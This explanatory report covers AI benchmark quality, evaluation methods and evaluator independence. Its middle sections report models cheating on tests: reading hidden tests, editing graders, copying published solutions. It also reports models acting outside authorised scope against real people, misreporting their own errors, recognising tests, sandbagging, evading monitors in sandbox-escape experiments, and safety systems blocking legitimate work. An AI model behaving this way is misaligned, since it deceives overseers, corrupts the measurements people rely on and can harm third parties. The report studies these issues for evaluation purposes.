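A private test set reduces the risk of contamination, but it also hides errors from outsiders. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam, and the Colorado researchers could check MMLU, because anyone can read those questions. Outsiders could see only 12 FrontierMath problems, and the benchmark was 19 months old when Epoch AI released the corrected version. Users of a private benchmark have to trust its owner to look for mistakes and admit them. Epoch AI did both, but a less careful owner could have left the errors in place unnoticed.

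Keeping the questions secret also makes testing harder. To avoid showing DeepSeek the FrontierMath questions, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, instead of DeepSeek's API. Fireworks' connection failed so often that Epoch AI scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3, which gave a less precise result.

Regularly renewed tests such as LiveCodeBench avoid some of these problems. They add questions written after a model's training ended, so the model cannot have memorised them, and they can publish the old questions for anyone to check. This works well where new questions appear anyway, as in programming contests. It would be very expensive for research-level mathematics, where one Tier 4 problem took its author several weeks. Evaluators must also run older models on each new set before they can compare scores across years.

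### Checking the benchmarks themselves

AI has made audits much less work. Gabor used it to check Terminal-Bench 2 fairly quickly, and recommends such audits along with finer version numbers, so that a score always refers to a known set of tasks. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that combines AI with statistics. For example, if strong models tend to fail a question that weak models answer correctly, the answer key may be wrong. In tests on nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method flagged turned out to be faulty. The method saves experts a lot of time, but the 84% figure gives little indication of how many faulty questions it missed.

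In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project meant to provide consistent information on benchmark quality, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Its public catalogue sorts the benchmarks it has reviewed into "verified", "flawed" and "not enough info". The last category is sensible because a benchmark without published tasks or documentation may be good or badly broken. Without the catalogue, a buyer comparing models would have to search through papers, changelogs and blog posts to find a test's known faults. Epoch AI also builds its own benchmarks, which someone else should ideally review.

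### What a test claims to measure

A benchmark with correct answers and no contamination can still fail to measure what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists call this a lack of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review led by the University of Oxford, checked 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences for this problem, with 29 experts as reviewers. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Measuring what matters*, roughly half of the benchmarks tested something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. Only half came with reasons to believe that they measured what they were supposed to. The review also found that 38% reused material from existing benchmarks or exams, which raises the risk of contamination, and that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

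The review makes eight recommendations. Authors should define what they are measuring, exclude everything else, choose representative tasks, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the claim that the test is valid. Excluding everything else is difficult. For example, GPQA Diamond tested formatting as well as science for the models that scored 15% or less because they put their answers in the wrong form.

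Exams written for people may not represent the real work that a model is being tested for. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* gives the example of medical exams, which cover only a small part of what doctors do. A medical school can assume that a student who passes also has many ordinary abilities that the exam leaves out, such as noticing that a patient is confused, but evaluators can't assume this about a language model.

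All the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects, and nearly half come from one, the web framework Django. A high score is good evidence that an agent can fix well-described bugs in mature Python code. Developers have often presented such scores as a measure of software engineering, which also includes deciding what to build, designing it and working in other languages.

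## What happens when a model cheats or recognises that it is being tested?

A faulty test can pass bad work by accident, as WebArena's judge did when it accepted the wrong length for a journey. An agent that can run code and search the web can also look for such faults deliberately. The evaluator then has to decide how much the score shows about the model's ability, and whether the model would have behaved differently if it had not suspected it was being tested.

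### What counts as cheating

The nonprofit METR defines cheating as improving a test result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. An unexpected solution is fine if the rules allow it. In METR's task of speeding up a backtesting tool, an agent that found a much faster algorithm than the task's author expected would deserve full credit, but one whose program just returned stored copies of the expected results would have cheated, even if it ran faster.

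Looking things up is harder to classify. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem with the help of an old preprint, as mathematicians often do. In a hacking exercise, GPT-5 found a published walkthrough online and submitted the secret code it contained. The US government's evaluator, CAISI, counts the second case as cheating because the agent used information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates, an attack on a real company's network.

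Epoch AI's board-game benchmark, EBR-bench, is a useful test of what counts as cheating. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play a fairly obscure card-based adventure game repeatedly, taking notes, and the benchmark measures whether their scores improve. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little sign of learning. In October, Epoch AI announced that GPT-6 Astra had "discovered a creative way to break" the benchmark.

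That one-line announcement doesn't show whether Astra cheated. If it found a combination of cards that wins every time within the rules, it played well, and the benchmark broke only because there was nothing left to learn. If it tampered with the software that keeps score, or read cards that should have been hidden, it cheated. EBR-bench can still produce informative results. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

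### Three time horizons for one model

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can distort a measurement. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

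In METR's simple harness, Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it obtained hidden code that showed the expected answer.

METR normally scores a cheating run as a failure. For Sol it also calculated the 50% time horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
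|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly in three runs, fails in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes those runs. None of these is necessarily the rate at which the model could solve the task honestly. The 30% figure assumes that the model would have failed all four runs without cheating, which underestimates a model that cheats because it is quicker. The 70% figure also measures how well the model gets around the test. The 50% figure assumes that the model would have solved the task as often in the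 excluded runs as in the others, but a model may cheat mostly when it is stuck.

Excluding Sol's cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting those runs as successes pushed the estimate far beyond 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and OpenAI-supplied scores on other benchmarks to judge that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

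The 11.3-hour figure is probably the most useful of the three, as a cautious estimate. Sol's honest ability is unlikely to be much lower unless METR missed a lot of cheating or was unlucky with its sample of tasks.

METR had run into the same problem before, on a smaller scale. In June 2025 it warned of increasingly clear cases of reward hacking (cheating) on its tasks. In April 2026 it added GPT-5.4 to its chart. An AI-generated news article by Smith, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives METR's preliminary results as 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours with the exploits counted.

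Counting cheating as success multiplied GPT-5.4's horizon by about 2.3 and Sol's by more than 20. Sol didn't necessarily cheat ten times as often, because once a model passes nearly all the long tasks, very few failures remain to limit the fitted curve, and a few more successes can multiply the horizon.

### How evaluators find cheating

Like METR, CAISI uses a language model to find suspicious runs. It built a tool that searches the transcripts of past tests, and people then checked every case of successful cheating. In late 2025 CAISI published what it had found:

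| Benchmark | How the model got the point | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking exercises) | Found a published solution online | GPT-5: three; o3: one |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 bug fixes) | Read a later version of the software, which contained the fix | o3: two |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | o4-mini: five |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks on known security flaws) | Produced the required effect without using the intended flaw | At least five models, on several tasks |

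Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. CAISI searched the Cybench runs of 14 models for guesses at a secret code. All 14 had guessed at least once, some in most of their attempts, and none guessed correctly. Several models edited the tests that would judge their work, but this had no effect because the grader restores the original tests first. These models are now old, and Sol's record suggests that newer ones can be much better at cheating.

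Five of o4-mini's 498 bug fixes passed by overfitting to the tests. CAISI points out that reading a few transcripts is not enough to catch something this rare. Someone who read 20 of the transcripts at random would have an 81% chance of seeing none of the five. Systematic searches can also find more ordinary problems that distort scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found refusals and faults in the tools when it went through 6,390 transcripts from its own tests.

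Every published cheating rate counts only detected cheating, and CAISI warns that its tool may miss cases. A model that cheats more subtly would therefore get a lower cheating rate and a higher score. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious and that OpenAI had reported it, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. That reasoning is fair for Sol, but METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

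Evaluators often do better to remove the opportunity to cheat. A new version of CVE-Bench closes several loopholes, and Terminal-Bench runs its tests in a second container that the agent never touches.

METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also change how often a model cheats, though it doesn't give figures for the effect. OpenAI's explanation of Sol's behaviour is consistent with this. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI blamed overeagerness to finish the task and a tendency to interpret instructions too permissively. Sol tends to assume that anything not forbidden is allowed. A clear list of forbidden strategies would probably reduce its cheating, but the model might also infer from the list that it is being tested.

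Training can change the rate even more. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model exceeds its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is the developer's own result and covers only one kind of overstepping, so it is weak evidence about whether Astra would exploit a faulty grader.

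### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The simplest way to look for it is to read the chain of thought. METR did this with GPT-5 in 2025 and sometimes found statements that the model was in a test and speculation about the test's purpose. METR also saw a good deal of reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one test before release, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is the highest recent figure and comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

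That number doesn't apply directly to tests of ability. An alignment evaluation usually puts the model in a staged situation where it could misbehave, and the staging may be easy to spot, whereas a mathematics problem looks much the same whether it comes from an evaluator or a student. A model that suspects an alignment evaluation can also get a better result by behaving well for the occasion, but it can't solve a hard problem just by knowing that the answer will be graded. Awareness of a test distorts a capability score mainly if it leads the model to cheat or hold back.

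A model can also consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines in detail a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. Anthropic uses tools to look inside the model, and an AI judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was linked to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

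Even this doesn't show whether the model would have behaved better, worse or about the same without the suspicion. cheema seems right to complain that Anthropic's report on the model gives hardly any estimate of the effect's direction or size. To find out, an evaluator would need to run the same situations with and without the signs of a test and compare what the model does.

Transformer reports that Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. This isn't necessarily good news, because Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing it down. Reading the chain of thought can't show which, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

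One way around the problem is to use material that doesn't look like a test. In what OpenAI calls deployment simulation, researchers take real conversations with an older model and let the new one respond instead. In about one case in 400 on coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Only the developer has such conversations in large numbers, so outside evaluators can't easily do the same.

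### When the model thinks nobody real is involved

A model can behave worse in a test than in real use, although people usually worry about the reverse. This happened in July 2026 in an AISI test where Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

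AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently decided that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently.

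Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought it was being tested. The incident supports their advice, because Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation was a poor guide to whether anyone could get hurt.

### Doing badly on purpose

A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if a high score on a dangerous skill would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. The British institute has found that models can sometimes sandbag when told to. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). That finding is about a year old, and much more capable models have come out since.

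Sandbagging is hard to rule out because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't find the right one or withheld it. In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game, an exercise in finding models with a hidden flaw, to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Evaluators can also compare a suspicious score with the model's results on related tasks, and investigate further if, for example, the model writes excellent software but fails simple security exercises.

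Open refusal has a similar effect on a score and is much easier to see. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, without triggering a monitor. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results for a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI excluded refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs. If the same refusal rate applied in that sandbox, counting refusals as failures would have cut the success rate to about 16%, and Mythos 5.2 would have looked hardly more capable than earlier models.

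## Do high scores mean that a model can do real work?

A model can score well on a sound test, without cheating, and still produce work that an employer would send back. To find out how often this happens, several evaluators now give models the kinds of work people are paid to do and compare the results with a professional's work or an employer's standards. The best scores have risen quickly, but most are still far below those on ordinary benchmarks.

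### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for clients on Upwork. Brand and Burnham (2026) explain how it works in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The agent gets instructions based on the client's brief, along with files such as photographs or floor plans. In one project, it has to use photographs to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Human judges, three per project in the original study, then look at the agent's work in a web viewer and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's.

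Freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project, and clients paid about $600. The judges need to see or hear the result, so most projects involve design, video, 3D models or music.

In late 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Scale AI calculated that this work would have earned $1,720, or less than $300 per project. That is about half the average price, so Manus seems to have succeeded mainly on small jobs. Of all the failed submissions, 45.6% were below the standard a client would accept, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as videos that stopped early or empty folders.

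Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at about 4%. By late October, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% (51 projects), GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% (50 projects) and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92% (43 projects). The first two models are effectively tied because they differ by only one project.

Some of this rise probably comes from better harnesses. The first agents had one hour for each project and little of the software they needed. The evaluators later allowed much more time and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so the early limits weren't the main obstacle for models of that generation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the evaluators now run each model in the strongest commercial harness for its family. This is a fairer test of what a customer could get today, but makes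 it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

Agents can also be limited by the tools they are given, whereas a freelancer would use the right program for the job. As of February, one harness used a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use weaker substitutes. Another relied on Google's Veo 3 to make videos, and Veo often garbles written text.

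Paying people to judge 240 projects is expensive, but an AI judge could miss serious faults if it can't reliably operate the software needed to inspect the projects. The Center for AI Safety describes a fake 3D render by GPT-5.5 that a judge could catch only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry.

### GDPval and its independent rerun

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of jobs. OpenAI picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, all from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, of which 220 are public. In one, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment company and prepares a quote for a possible client, using a price spreadsheet and international standards that it must find online. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average.

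Expert judges compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), while the top score on the RLI was 4%.

Both scores count the cases in which judges found the model's work at least as good as a human's, so the scoring rules don't explain this difference. But the tasks are very different. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, usually to produce documents and spreadsheets, which models handle much better than video or 3D design. RLI projects also take people about four times as long. They were real commissions, whereas experts devised the GDPval tasks for the test.

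GDPval may also be somewhat too generous. Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI has said little about how its judges compared the work, so the judges may have been swayed by a polished appearance that wouldn't satisfy a paying customer. About 5% of the tasks are set in a period that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is much easier with hindsight.

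Artificial Analysis independently runs the public tasks as GDPval-AA, using the same harness for every model. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro in early 2026, compares two models' outputs, and the results produce an Elo rating. Because the comparison doesn't include human work, the rating can show that one model does better than another but not whether either matches a professional, and it can't be converted into a figure comparable with OpenAI's 74%.

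In the rerun, Claude Opus 4.6 finished well ahead of GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which had scored 71% in OpenAI's own test. This suggests that OpenAI's published figure was not the best available. Using an AI judge is a weakness, though probably a smaller one here than it would be for 3D models. When OpenAI tried an automated grader on GDPval, the grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

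Developers can raise a model's GDPval-AA rating a great deal by training it on similar tasks. *WorkPilot Performance Lifted by 112,000 AI Tasks* (Voss, 2026) reports that one model's rating rose from 879 to 1565 after training on 112,686 work tasks across 612 occupations, all generated by a system called WorkFactory. On the usual Elo scale, the trained model would win about 98% of comparisons with the original. Nobody has tested whether the model also improved at other kinds of work, so it is unclear how much more useful it became.

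### Eleven tasks from Epoch AI's own staff

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks like those its employees do, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Epoch AI reports that each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

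In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that graders judged the models' work by the same criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would be willing to automate a task only if a model met 100% of them, and it would have rejected or revised every submission if an employee had handed it in.

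The criteria the models met may have been the easy ones, so the 65% doesn't mean that they did two-thirds of the job. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the tested models, although its own mistake had caused them. A manager would be much more worried by an employee who did this than by one who made the same mistake but noticed it.

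In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple one. Leading models did better on clearly defined coding and data analysis tasks, but open-weight models had trouble even with those.

Models have passed the employee standard on at least one kind of work. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. In an earlier trial in February, a researcher tried to hand some of his own work to AI, and it failed every task.

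A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, even though the two in the title had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Eleven tasks from one small research organisation can't represent office work in general. The conditions were also stricter than most employees face, since a new employee can usually ask questions and get comments on a first draft. The results are good evidence that these models can't yet work at Epoch AI unsupervised. They are much weaker evidence about how useful the models would be to someone who checks and corrects their work. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

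Strict scoring also produces low scores on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November. The tasks cover 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first at 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second at 16.4%. The legal and finance tasks normally give no partial credit. Some models also lost points because their safety systems blocked work in biology, cybersecurity or AI alignment. Their scores are therefore a poor measure of their ability in those fields, but a fair measure of what a customer would get.

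### Work without quick feedback

In one judgment task from METR's November 2026 update, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work. Both can be true, because a design may just meet the minimum standard for a competent proposal without being worth METR's time and money. Models have still improved, since METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

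These results depend on the opinions of a few specialists, and those who graded the evaluation designs may have had strong views about what a good evaluation looks like. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The time horizon is based on thousands of automatically scored runs, and nobody can collect expert opinions on that scale.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also tests open-ended research, but it gives a numerical score. The agent has to invent a machine-learning technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent paper the agent has never seen. In the first version, the human technique was a way for a model to teach itself from its previous mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands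 of dollars' worth of computing. The comparison is with only one paper, and a human researcher asked to match a particular successful discovery might also fail.

### Code that passes the tests

Programming offers the clearest comparison of automatic and human scoring, because people can review the same code that the automatic tests scored. In August 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but METR judged that none of it was ready to add to the projects. Typical faults included missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code.

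METR did a larger study of this kind in March 2026, using the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers of some of the projects reviewed agents' fixes and would have rejected about half of the ones that had passed the tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so the share may be quite different for current models. Human reviewers also disagree with each other and sometimes reject good human work, and a rejected fix may need only a few minutes of tidying. But a score that counts every fix that passes the tests as a success clearly overestimates how much of the work is finished.

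### What OpenAI sees on its own tasks

Developers can see how often their own staff get a finished result from an agent, which outside evaluators rarely can. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models' success rate without human help on tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% to 46%. It also found that models did worse on work assigned by its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

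A success rate of 46% implies a 50% time horizon of roughly two to four hours on this work. On METR's new tasks, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish jobs that take a person about a week, which is at least ten times as long. The two figures come from different tasks and possibly different models, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

OpenAI cautions that the tasks its employees choose have changed over time. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if employees give the agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned which jobs suit an agent and keep the rest for themselves. OpenAI produced these figures and has an interest in showing progress, so its admission that agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks is more credible.

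### Why the scores differ

| Test | Work | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks in 44 occupations | Work at least as good as a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | 11 tasks from one research group | Criteria met, averaged over tasks | 65% (October 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Facts checked by an AI judge | 30% (February 2026) |
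| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Work at least as good as the freelancer's | 21% (October 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 specialist fields | Tasks solved, mostly without partial credit in law and finance | 19% (November 2026) |

A common explanation for models' disappointing results at work is that they lack context, the background knowledge about a company and its customers that employees pick up over months. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, gives this some support. Its tasks take experts two hours, but it hides the relevant documents among unrelated files and half-finished projects, and the best model in February scored only 30%. Models scored much higher on GDPval, whose tasks take seven hours but come with everything the model needs except what it must look up online. But Mercor also revised its tasks to make them harder for models, which could account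 for much of the difference.

Missing context can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, where the agent gets all the information it needs. It also doesn't explain the cluttered chart at Epoch AI, since Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow. Context probably matters more in large companies, where much of what an employee needs to know isn't written down, but none of these studies tests that.

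Stronger evidence shows that models fall short of standards that automatic tests don't check. Reviewers rejected code that worked, and poor quality was the most common fault in the failed freelance projects. This kind of gap can be fairly easy to close when someone can describe the standard. For example, a team can tell an agent to write documentation and follow the team's style guide, and add automatic checks for both.

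Weak judgment is harder to fix with better instructions. Astra had all the information it needed to realise that its token limit had caused the missing answers, and no hidden standard was involved. The InnovationEval results also suggest this, because the agents could measure whether their ideas worked and still found little that helped. Both cases involve research, so they show less about routine office work, which may require fewer judgments of this kind.

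How developers train models may explain why judgment and quality lag behind. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is trained to favour the ones that succeed. This is easiest when a program can check whether a solution works. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other work may not have sped up in the same way. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where agents fix and extend real software, while no model gets much above 21% on freelance projects.

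Slay the Spire, a strategy game that requires long stretches of play and planning, offers a similar example. Players can clearly see whether they have won. According to Epoch AI, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty within six months. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain why models fail at paid projects. But GPT-6 Astra won only 17% of runs at the hardest setting, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players, so clear feedback doesn't guarantee that models will play as well as top humans.

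The training explanation fits the overall pattern best, but models may still improve at work that is hard to check. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose about eightfold in a year, although nobody can reliably grade those projects automatically. Some of what models learn from checkable tasks apparently carries over, and developers are also finding ways to train on office work more directly, as the WorkFactory result suggests. An employer deciding what to hand over today would learn more from trying a model on a dozen past jobs and having the usual reviewer judge the results than from any of these averages.

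## How independent are the evaluators?

Outside evaluators can still have reasons to please AI developers, because many depend on them for money, access to models or permission to publish. An evaluator may be independent in one of these respects but not in another. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies, but in June 2026 OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing some conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. Independence also depends on who chooses what to test and which results to report.

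### Who pays

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. The contract had kept Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until then, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

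The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power, on a different set of problems. But the secrecy made people suspicious, and at first Epoch AI had no finished set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see. It later held back some of the solutions, and it now publishes what OpenAI can access.

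Scale AI ranks models made by Meta, which bought 49% of the company for about $14.3 billion in June 2025. Scale AI's chief executive left to run Meta's new AI laboratory. Scale Labs displays 19 leaderboards, and Meta's Muse models come first on at least five of them. They take all three top places in finance, law and crisis support. The leaderboard page doesn't mention Meta's stake.

The evaluator's ties to Meta don't show that the rankings are biased. No Meta model is in the top three for freelance projects or for fixing large software projects, where a biased evaluator would have had just as much reason to favor Meta. Still, the finance and law results would be more convincing if an evaluator with no ties to Meta got the same results.

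Companies that sell services to the developers they rank, such as Artificial Analysis, have a milder conflict of interest. A developer unhappy with its rank can stop buying from them, but they would also lose sales if nobody trusted their rankings.

METR has stricter funding rules than most evaluators. It refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees. It does accept free tokens from the companies, and these are worth a lot of money because a single test can cost thousands of dollars. Tokens are less of a problem than cash because METR uses them up on the work, though a company could still stop supplying them.

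Rules about money also don't cover personal ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. During METR's recent work at Anthropic, one member of the team discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

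That is a reasonable way to handle one case, but it can't solve the general problem. Few people know how to test frontier models, and the developers want to hire many of those who do.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's criteria for evaluators, including that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates. It also names the consulting firm Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. In December 2025, Accenture had announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

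### What an evaluator can see

An evaluator can draw only the conclusions that its access supports.

| Access | What the evaluator can find out | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | How well the released model performs for customers | What the model could do if it didn't refuse |
| Version from before release | The same, early enough for the developer to act on it | Whether later changes to the model matter |
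| Version with fewer safeguards | What someone could do who got around the safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to get around |
| Raw chain of thought | Whether the model writes about cheating, holding back or being in a test | What the model leaves unwritten |
| Developer's answers to questions | How the developer trained the model and uses it internally | Whether the answers are true |
| Employee-like access | How the company monitors its own agents, and whether its claims fit its records | Anything the company keeps from the evaluator |

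Open-weight models are a special case. Evaluators can even retrain them, but may know nothing about how the developer trained them.

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and concluded that the model posed little risk of the kinds it studied. That conclusion relied partly on assurances from OpenAI, which METR listed and said it had not verified. OpenAI stated, among other things, that it hadn't suppressed the relevant abilities, had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. If one of these assurances had been false, the measured horizon could have been much too low, and the test might not have revealed the error.

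When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's reports of internal incidents. Even so, it wrote that ordinary testing before release can't establish whether training is teaching models to evade the company's monitoring. An evaluator needs deep access to the company's internal systems to establish that.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun to give METR employee-level access. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

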